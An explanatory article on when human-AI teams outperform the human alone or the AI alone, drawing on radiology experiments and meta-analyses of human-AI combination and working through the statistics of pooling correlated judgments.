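# Combining humans and AI tools: when the pair beats either alone, and when it meets its target but misses its purpose

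## What it means for a combination to work

In a human-AI combination, which researchers also call a human-AI team, a person and an AI system both contribute to one result. For example, doctors read scans with software that estimates the chance of disease, programmers edit code that a model has drafted, and forecasters adjust a statistical prediction when they know something the statistics leave out. The usual argument for combining them is that people and machines are good at different things, so together they should do better than either alone. Whether they do depends on how "better" is defined and which outcomes people choose to measure.

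Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with only the image. For others, they also had the patient's clinical history, the output of an AI system called CheXpert, or both. CheXpert was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gives a probability for each of several findings, based on the image alone. The researchers scored every reading against the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

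The experiment allows a comparison of the human alone, the AI alone, and both together. Human and AI are compared by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect). CheXpert alone reached 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Yet radiologists who could see its output were, on average, no more accurate than those who could not, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. An ideal decision-maker with both sets of judgments would have reached 0.88, so combining them could have improved on the AI alone.

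### Two standards of success

*Augmentation* means that the combination does better than the human alone. *Complementarity* means that it does better than the human alone and also better than the AI alone; some papers call this synergy. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, define complementarity through loss, the average error over a set of cases. The team's loss must be strictly below the smaller of the two separate losses:

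L(team) < min( L(human), L(AI) )

Suppose that a radiologist alone is right in 80% of cases, an AI system alone in 90%, and the radiologist with the AI's advice in 86%. This is augmentation, because the radiologist does better with the AI than without it. It is not complementarity, because the pair does worse than the AI alone. A hospital that compared only the radiologist's results with and without AI could correctly report a gain of six percentage points but miss that the AI alone would have done four points better than the pair.

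The oversight is easy to make because many studies do not measure how the human alone, the AI alone and the pair each perform. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Eleven compared the AI alone with human readers, six compared readers with and without AI, and only four made both comparisons.

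When studies measure the human alone, the AI alone and the pair, the pair sometimes scores highest and sometimes doesn't. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled sensitivity (the share of real fractures found) of 0.83 for unaided humans, 0.89 for AI alone and 0.88 for humans with AI. That looks like augmentation without complementarity, although only three studies supply the figure for the pair, and the 0.01 gap is well within the margin of error. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports a case of complementarity on a combined measure of missed and false classifications: senior radiologists scored 51.10% alone, the AI 52.94%, and the seniors with the AI 54.97%. The study had only six radiologists across three levels of experience, so it shows that complementarity can happen but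 gives little evidence of how often. Hemmer and colleagues note that most teams studied so far have performed worse than the AI alone.

Whether a combination beats both partners also depends on how close they are in skill. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models schemes for dividing mammograms between an AI system and a radiologist of middling skill. On one dataset, the combination did better than the radiologist but worse than the AI in every scenario, because the AI was so much better than the radiologist. The paper also finds that a combination can beat both when they are more closely matched.

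### When augmentation is enough

In many studies, people improved with AI help only because the AI was better than they were. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a human should be involved in such cases, since following the AI every time would also improve on the unaided human. It treats augmentation, where the pair beats the human alone, as the minimum to expect, and complementarity, where the pair beats either alone, as the more compelling result. It makes an exception for cases where ethical or legal considerations require a person.

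Such cases are common. Agarwal and colleagues point to considerable legal and regulatory obstacles to full automation in radiology, and note that the tools the US Food and Drug Administration approves for clinical decisions typically support a clinician rather than operate on their own. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) argue on ethical grounds that people must set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions, because an AI system cannot be held responsible for harm. Safety is another reason to keep people involved, since AI systems can fail silently and with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions, and good average accuracy on a test set does little to prevent this.

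Under a rule of this kind, nobody may choose the AI alone, so the fair comparison is with the unaided person. The figure for the AI alone is still useful for working out how much accuracy the rule loses. In the invented hospital, the loss is four correct answers in every hundred, which a regulator might reasonably accept or reject.

### Where the extra strength comes from

Complementarity is possible only if the human and the AI sometimes give different answers. Hemmer and colleagues trace the useful differences to two sources.

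One reason a combination can work is that the human and the AI have different information. A radiologist may have talked to the patient or read the medical record, while the AI has only the image. The AI can also have information the human lacks, as when a driving-assistance system uses laser measurements that the driver cannot perceive. In the chest X-ray experiment, access to the clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' standard, so they had useful information that CheXpert lacked.

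The other source is different capabilities. Two readers can process the same image differently. People can learn a task from a handful of examples and draw on a general understanding of the world. AI models usually need far more examples, but they can detect variations too small for a person to notice.

Hemmer and colleagues use 25 imaginary cases to show how much such differences could help. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, but both are wrong on only 5. The human is therefore right in 8 of the cases the AI gets wrong, and a team that always picked the partner with the right answer would cut the AI's 13 errors to 5. To solve the remaining 5, the partners would have to reach an answer that neither had at the start. For example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and the AI's output is "no cancer". The radiologist then looks at the region of the scan behind that output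 and correctly diagnoses a benign tumour. A real team would capture only part of this potential improvement. In the paper's illustration, the team makes 9 errors because it recovers 3 of the 8 cases and solves 3 of the 5, but gets 2 wrong that the AI alone had right.

They then tested each source in an experiment with volunteers recruited online. In the test of information, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then with an AI estimate. Everyone saw the same table of facts that the AI used, and about half also saw a photograph of the house. The AI alone was off by $163,080 on average. With the AI's help, people without the photograph were off by $160,095, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone. People with the photograph were off by $148,009, which was a statistically significant improvement.

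In the test of capabilities, 144 people classified 15 distorted pictures with the help of one of two AI models. Both models got 26.7% of the pictures wrong, but the researchers had trained one of them to do well on pictures that people find hard. People alone were wrong about 30% of the time. Their error rate fell to 24.7% with the ordinary model and to 14.6% with the specially trained one. So two AI systems with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much they help the person using them. Because the researchers chose the 15 pictures so that the models would tie on accuracy and make different mistakes, the size of the effect shows what is possible, not what to expect in an ordinary workplace.

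### Five ways to combine

There are five basic arrangements, and many real systems mix them:

- In pooling, the human and the AI answer separately, and a fixed rule such as an average merges the two answers.
- In routing, also called deferral, a rule decides case by case whether the human or the AI gives the answer.
- In advice, the AI makes a recommendation and the human takes the final decision.
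- In splitting a job, the human and the AI do different parts of the same piece of work.
- In checking, the AI produces the result and the human inspects it before anyone relies on it.

The chest X-ray experiment tested advice, which both of Hemmer and colleagues' experiments also used. Some researchers think medicine has relied too heavily on advice. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose clearer boundaries. Two of their models split the job. The AI might prepare the clinical context before the radiologist interprets the scan, or the radiologist might read the scan first and leave the report to the AI. The third model is mainly routing, with some cases going to the AI, some to the radiologist and the rest to both.

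### Better at what?

So far "better" has meant a lower error rate, but a combination can reduce one kind of error without reducing another. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists examined children's abdominal X-rays for intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Specificity, the share of children without the condition whom the reader correctly clears, was 77.1% for the radiologists alone, 81.7% for the AI alone and 93% for the radiologists with the AI, so the combination achieved complementarity on this measure. Sensitivity, the share of affected children whom the reader catches, was 49.7% for the radiologists alone, 81.7% for the AI alone and 47.6% for the two together, so on this measure the combination did not achieve even augmentation. Anyone more worried about missed cases than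 false alarms would prefer the AI alone.

Even within a single experiment, whether AI appears to help can depend on the measure. Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured how far the radiologists' stated probabilities were from the specialists' standard on two broad findings, and saw no significant benefit from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, converted the probabilities in the same public data into yes-or-no answers on 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a small augmentation by that measure.

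All of these numbers are metrics. A *metric* is the quantity that people measure and reward, and an *outcome* is the result that they actually want. In medicine the outcome is healthier patients, and agreement with a panel of specialists is a stand-in for it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed the introduction of an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs across a hospital system, with more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while patient mortality did not change. The increase is good news for a hospital short of radiologists, but the study offers no sign that the tool saved lives. Most research does not measure outcomes at all. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, none of which assessed what happened to patients, and they warn against equating better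 accuracy with clinical benefit. Work can also bring benefits that nobody set as a goal, such as the practice that keeps a radiologist skilled, and these rarely appear in any metric.

### The case against complementarity as a gold standard

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity is too limited a notion to be the field's goal. Researchers can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whose judgment to trust about a current patient. It is also purely relative. A poor doctor and a poor AI system achieve complementarity if they do slightly better together than either does alone, but a perfect AI system makes complementarity impossible because nothing can beat zero errors. A team can do better on average and still do worse for a subgroup of patients.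 The definition also leaves out the size of the gain and the time and effort it took.

The complaint about timing applies to every measure of accuracy, as Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody stops measuring accuracy because of it. The other complaints are harder to answer. They leave the definition intact but limit what anyone can conclude when a team meets it.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence about whether a way of working is reliable. A patient or a manager has reason to accept a team's answer if the process behind it usually gives good answers, and a record of complementarity supports that belief. So do sound validation, a well-chosen target, staff training and monitoring after each software update. They also propose a test of *efficient* complementarity, which subtracts the cost of working together from the gain:

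net gain = min( L(human), L(AI) ) − L(team) − λ × cost

Here λ is the improvement that an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose a team makes two fewer errors per hundred cases than the better partner alone, but takes three extra minutes per case. If the hospital demands half an error fewer per hundred cases for each extra minute, the net gain is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the combination is just worth having. At five extra minutes, the net gain falls to −0.5, so the combination is not worth having. The formula does not supply λ, and two hospitals could reasonably choose different values, so Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to publish and defend the value they use.

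The chest X-ray data show how much the value placed on human time can matter. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, scored part of the data on a scale from 0 to 1. On airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, radiologists with AI scored 0.771 and the AI alone scored 0.697. On abnormalities of the heart and the central chest, the AI alone scored higher, with 0.768 against 0.743 for radiologists with AI. Gao and colleagues then deducted points on the same scale for each use of a radiologist. A deduction above 0.074 outweighs the radiologists' lead on airspace opacity, and at 0.10 their method gave every test image to the AI.

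Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to legally require complementarity, where a human and an AI tool together do better than either alone. A hospital that had to prove complementarity would have a reason to focus on raising its score, and could neglect the other things that make a diagnosis trustworthy.

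## What the experiments show on average

Combining humans and AI improves performance in some experiments and worsens it in others, so pooled results are a better guide than single experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how the human alone, the AI alone and the pair each performed. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, describe 106 experiments. Many tested several conditions or used several measures, so they yielded 370 separate comparisons, known as effect sizes.

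The experiments measured performance in different units, such as accuracy, size of error and rated quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison to *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of scores among participants:

g ≈ (average of the pair − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

The full formula adds a small correction, because studies with few participants tend to overstate differences. If people with AI get 70% of cases right, people alone get 65%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then g is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the same gain would give a g of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means that the pair did worse than the baseline.

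### Better than the human, worse than the better partner

On average, the pairs did better than the human alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). So the average combination achieved augmentation but not complementarity. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the pairs scored a little over two points below the better partner.

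The pair beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks. Across all 370 comparisons, pairs did slightly better than the AI alone, by 0.30, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pairs could still do worse on average than the better partner because that partner was sometimes the human and sometimes the AI, and the pair often scored between the two.

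The gain over the human alone may be somewhat inflated. Smaller studies reported larger gains, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no similar sign of bias in the loss against the better partner, and that loss stayed between −0.19 and −0.28 whichever single paper they left out.

### What made a difference

Vaccaro and colleagues then compared groups of experiments to see when pairs did well. The table gives g against the better partner.

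| Group | Comparisons | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI explained its answer | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
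| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |

The pair's performance depended most on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The pair usually beat both partners when the human was better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The type of task also mattered. In a decision task, people choose from a set of options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, although the gain in creation tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. But in most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each did the whole job.

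Explanations and displayed confidence made no significant difference, although researchers had put much of their effort into both. Experts did no better than non-experts on this measure either.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that explanations had failed because participants could not learn from them. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. The pair's g against the better partner was −0.31 when people got explanations without feedback and +0.30 when they got both, but the second figure rests on only 24 comparisons and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so the ones that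 offered it may have differed in other ways.

### One design, two results

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the role of relative skill with a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Online workers classified 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, identifying birds or labelling satellite images. About 25 people took part in each version of each task. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was right on 22 of the 30 items (73%), but told participants it was 90% accurate.

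On hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. The pair did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews but better than either alone on birds, even though the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same.

The people in both pairs apparently saw warnings as well as the AI's answers. The simulated AI made seven of its eight mistakes on two kinds of item, and the figures for the pairs match the condition in which participants saw a warning on those items. A warning might say that the AI was only 20% accurate on reviews of that type. Participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did not do significantly better than unaided people on either task.

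To explain the two results, Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Malone repeated the idea in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The bird task fits this hypothesis well. The AI sometimes confused two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw its answers without a warning did worse on these birds than people with no AI. Those who saw the warning did better, because they could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew to look for themselves.

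On the hotel reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they applied to. But each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have given the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. A participant who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the flagged ones would have got 26 of 30 right (87%) with no skill at spotting fakes. People who were weak at the task were also weak at using information about the AI, as the hypothesis predicts.

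When classifying satellite images, people alone got about 90% right and noticed the AI's typical mistakes without being warned about them, so they judged well when to trust it. The pair still did not do significantly better than people alone, because the AI was right only 73% of the time and contributed little.

### Better judgment or a head start?

A simpler explanation accounts for much of the same pattern. In over 95% of the AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. When the human is the better partner, any net benefit from that input puts the pair ahead of both, but when the AI is better, the benefit must exceed the human's initial gap with the AI. AI help raised people's accuracy by 14 points on hotel reviews and 9 points on birds, but on hotel reviews people had started 18 points behind the AI, so the pair still did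 worse than the AI alone. Across the meta-analysis, pairs also gained more over the human alone when the AI was the better partner (0.74) than when the human was (0.40).

To separate good judgment from a head start, researchers need to know what people do when they disagree with the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected this information from seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The last two columns below come from their counts. Clinicians who were good at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI would have a high figure in the first of these columns and a low one in the second.

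| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Pair | Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Ulcerative colitis endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Small-bowel endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
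| Bleeding risk in endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |

The pair beat either the clinicians or the AI alone in the three studies where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and in no others, which matches the pattern in the meta-analysis. Clinicians were also good at telling when to change their minds in the spinal X-ray and colorectal endoscopy studies, but not in the ulcerative colitis study. The gap between the last two columns is smaller there than in three of the four studies where the AI was better, but the pair still came out slightly ahead because the clinicians were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

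The two studies in which clinicians showed the best judgment were also the only two that used a real AI tool rather than a simulated one, so the tool's mistakes may have been easier to recognize. Seven studies are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that good judgment makes the gain larger, though a head start can be enough for a small one.

Campagner and colleagues' counts show that, in all four studies, clinicians lost far more cases by keeping a wrong answer than by giving up a right one (238 against 21 in the knee study). The clinicians would have done better to follow the AI more often. The paper instead describes the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

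### How far the averages reach

The human nearly always made the final decision, so the meta-analysis is mostly evidence about AI advice. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between human and AI in advance. Their average g against the better partner was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is very weak evidence on whether dividing the task helps or hurts. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, because there was no separate score to compare with the pair's.

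The results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute 97.7% of the variation in g against the better partner to something other than sampling error. They estimate the variance of the underlying effects at 1.19, so the standard deviation is about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. A hospital or a company therefore cannot infer much about its own system from the average of −0.23.

Averages can also hide rare, serious errors. One reviewer gave such errors as the main reason to keep people involved in high-stakes decisions, according to the *Peer Review Information* that Nature Human Behaviour published for the paper. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and recommend measures that weight errors by how serious they are, but few of the experiments would have had enough cases to detect a rare failure.

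### Does the pattern hold for newer AI?

The experiments up to June 2023 mostly used older systems built for a single task, not generative AI such as chatbots. Average g against the better partner rose from −0.56 for papers from 2020 and −0.47 for 2021 to 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023, which gave some reason to expect improvement.

The improvement did not carry over to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 420 peer-reviewed papers and 1,955 comparisons, all with generative AI and almost none from the earlier set. On average, the pairs again did better than the human alone (g = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever partner did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments,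 because most studies still do not test the AI alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

Some details differed from the earlier analysis. Pairs did better when the human and the AI had separate parts of the job, a difference that the earlier analysis had too few experiments to detect. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over the human alone. The earlier advantage of having a stronger human looks weaker, since pairs clearly beat people working alone only when the AI was the better partner. The AutoAnalysis researchers tested many such factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so these findings still need to be tested in new experiments.

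AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers. A second AI system from a different developer rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the originals on abstracts and 83% on full papers, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks were similarly small.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone.

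The pattern holds for generative AI in general. There is less evidence for the strongest models of late 2026, because experiments take months to run and pass peer review, and new models keep arriving in the meantime. If those models outperform people at more tasks, more pairs will be working on the kind of task where the 2024 analysis found the largest losses.

There are recent exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with help from a standard ordering algorithm, a language model or both. People with both tools scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: a person with only the algorithm, or the language model using the algorithm without a person.

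*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) studied conversation with a chatbot, using 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. On their own, people got 55.5% right, the AI model GPT-4o got 71%, and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with Llama raised it by an estimated 16, even though Llama alone did worse than the average person. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

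Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received AI advice with explanations but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The contrast suggests that being able to question an AI can matter as much as its accuracy, although the two experiments also used different tasks and AI systems. Both chatbots date from 2024, and people could add much less to a newer model that answers nearly all such questions correctly.

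## Why different mistakes can add up to better answers

In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's answer before deciding, so the results depended partly on how well people use advice. Combining two separate answers by a fixed rule removes that dependence. The possible gain then depends on how accurate the person and the AI each are, and on their *error correlation*, which is how much they tend to be wrong on the same cases or in the same direction. A correlation of 0 means that one's mistakes don't help predict the other's, while 1 means that they always go wrong together.

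### Averaging two estimates

Suppose that a valuer and an AI system each estimate house prices. Neither is systematically too high or too low, but the AI's errors have a standard deviation of $10,000 and the valuer's have one of $20,000. In units of $10,000, their error sizes are s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2. If the valuer's estimate gets a weight of w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the variance (the average squared error) of the mix is

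variance = (1 − w)² s₁² + w² s₂² + 2w(1 − w) r s₁ s₂

where r is the error correlation. Squaring the weights shrinks each partner's own error, and this is the source of the gain. The last term adds back the error that they share.

To see whether the valuer deserves any weight at all, start from w = 0 and raise it slightly. The variance then changes at a rate of 2s₁(r s₂ − s₁), which is negative only if

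r < s₁ / s₂

So a weighted average can beat the better source only if the error correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger. In this example the ratio is 0.5.

| Error correlation | Best weight for the valuer | Variance of the best mix | Variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
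| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The AI alone has a variance of 1. With independent errors, giving the valuer a fifth of the weight cuts the variance to 0.8 and the typical error from $10,000 to about $8,900, even though the valuer's errors are twice as large. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain is zero. The plain average is worse than the AI alone in every row but the first, so someone who combines the estimates without knowing the right weights can easily lose accuracy. If the partners are equally skilled, each with an error size of 1, their plain average has a variance of (1 + r)/2, which is better than either alone whenever the correlation r is below 1.

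Above the limit, a gain is still possible in theory if the rule gives the valuer a negative weight. At a correlation of 0.8, the best rule takes 1.33 times the AI's estimate and subtracts 0.33 times the valuer's, which lowers the variance to 0.8. This works because the valuer's estimate mostly reveals the error they share. But the rule is fragile, because its variance is 1.33 if the true correlation is 0.5.

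All of this assumes that errors average out to zero. If the valuer and the AI both price houses too high, any average of their prices will also be too high.

### Choosing between two yes-or-no answers

Nobody can average "cancer" and "no cancer". Suppose that a doctor is right in 80% of cases and an AI system in 85%, and that their errors are independent:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 68% | 12% |
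| **Doctor wrong** | 17% | 3% |

The person, the AI, or both are right in 97% of cases. Both are right in 68%, and in the other 29% they disagree and someone has to choose between their answers. Choosing at random gives 68% + 14.5% = 82.5% accuracy, which is worse than the AI's 85% alone. The AI is right in 17 of every 29 disagreements, so a chooser must be right in more than 17/29, or 58.6%, of them to beat it.

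Correlated errors make this harder. If the error correlation is 0.5, both are wrong in about 10% of cases, so even a perfect chooser reaches only about 90% accuracy. The two now disagree in fewer cases, about 15%, and the chooser must be right in 67% of them, more than before.

The simplest further information the chooser needs is how common the condition is. Campagner and colleagues describe a rule called diagnostic skepticism, which gives a positive answer only if the human and the AI both do, and note that it can help when the condition is rare. Suppose that one patient in ten is ill and that the accuracies in the table hold for ill and healthy patients alike. Answering "no" whenever the two disagree is then right 90% of the time, and overall accuracy rises to 94%. However, the rule catches only 68% of ill patients, while the AI alone catches 85%. The gain in accuracy comes entirely from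 fewer false alarms, and a cancer clinic might not accept more missed cases in exchange.

### Letting confidence decide

A better guide is how sure each partner is about the particular case. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition systems sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category. A statistical model then learned from photographs with known answers how to combine the judgments of any two of these classifiers, human or machine.

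Two opinions are often better than one whoever gives them, so the researchers set an unusual standard by asking whether a human paired with a machine beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. The mixed pair often did, because humans and machines made different mistakes. The model's estimated correlation between the underlying scores of a human and a machine was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines.

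Adding a less accurate machine to a human sometimes helped more than adding a second human, and a less accurate human could sometimes help a machine more than a second machine would. But this happened only within a fairly narrow range of skill differences. AlexNet, the weakest system, was often too inaccurate to help a person more than another person would. In the model, as in the averaging formula, a higher correlation hurts the mixed pair only while it is below the ratio of the weaker partner's signal to the stronger's.

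Confidence mattered most on the hardest photographs. Mixed pairs got 63.6% of these right when the model used only the chosen categories, 68.6% when it also used the human's confidence, and 70.7% when it used the machine's confidence instead. They reached 74.8% when it used both and corrected for each partner's typical confusions. The machine's confidence helped more partly because it covered all 16 categories, while people rated only the category they had chosen. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the same method to language models, basing the machine's confidence on how improbable the text of each possible answer is under the model.

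Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that no rule using only the two answers and the two confidence scores can beat both partners unless the correlation between their errors is below a critical value. For two equally accurate partners not far above chance, this value is roughly their accuracy. Two radiologists who are each right in 75% of cases could then gain from pooling their answers at an error correlation of 0.40, but not at 0.80. For questions with K possible answers, the threshold is divided by √(K − 1), so with 16 categories it falls from 0.75 to about 0.19.

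Similar mistakes do limit the gain, but the claim that no gain is possible above the threshold is too strong. If two equally good signals have normally distributed errors, adding them beats either alone at any correlation below 1, as with house prices. In that standard model, the two radiologists with a correlation of 0.80 would still gain about 0.2 percentage points. The threshold is better read as a rough sign of where the gain becomes too small to matter.

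### What no rule can guarantee

Steyvers and colleagues used photographs with known answers to fit their model to the relationship between human and machine answers. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a limit on combining answers without such information. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which each partner gives a *calibrated* probability, meaning that the condition is present in 80% of the cases where that partner states 80%. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into one answer. Without assumptions about how the two partners' probabilities relate, any rule that doesn't, in effect, always follow the same partner can do worse than even the less accurate partner.

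An invented example with 100 patients shows how pooling two well-calibrated partners can go wrong:

| Patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Average | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | 80% | ill |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | 60% | healthy |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | 60% | healthy |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 40% | ill |

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. Each states 80% for 75 patients, of whom 60 are ill, and 40% for the other 25, of whom 10 are ill. If anything above 50% counts as "ill", each alone classifies 75 patients correctly. Averaging their numbers classifies only 60 correctly, and so does following whoever is more confident. But someone with records of past cases could learn that these patients are healthy when the two disagree and ill when both say 40%, and would get all 100 right. Calibration makes each partner's number reliable on its own, but not necessarily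 once the other partner's answer is known.

The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated partner who is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Even 95% confidence is not enough for the guarantee. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one partner the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that pooling usually fails, but successful pooling needs either independent errors, which nobody can take for granted, or data on how the two partners' errors are related.

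Such data can show which partner to trust on which kind of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when this is enough to beat both. In one of their examples, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease, and half of the patients are of each type. The figures are average errors in grades:

| | Doctor | Algorithm | Doctor's weight | Together |
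|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The pair beats the algorithm because the doctor gets more weight on the patients the doctor grades better. In general, the pair wins if

(H − A) × average weight < covariance(weight, a − h)

where H and A are the average errors of the human and the algorithm, h and a are their errors on each type of case, and the weight is the human's. The left side is the cost of listening to a partner who is worse on average, here 0.125. The right side measures how well the weight follows the human's advantage, here 0.175. The difference of 0.05 is exactly the gain over the algorithm. When Donahue and colleagues keep the weights and the averages but make the two types less different, the pair's error rises to 0.53 and the gain disappears.

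They also prove that combining two partners' answers with a fixed weight can never beat both partners. This is consistent with the house-price example because their model assumes that, on each type of case, the pair's error lies between the two partners' errors. That assumption rules out cancellation, as when one valuation is $10,000 too high, the other is $10,000 too low and their average is exactly right. Their result therefore applies to gains from knowing which partner to trust, while the averaging formula describes gains from cancelling errors.

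Under the same assumption, a pair that beats both partners must do worse than the human alone on at least one type of case. In the table, the error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to age groups or ethnic groups, a system that improves the average will give one group worse care than before.

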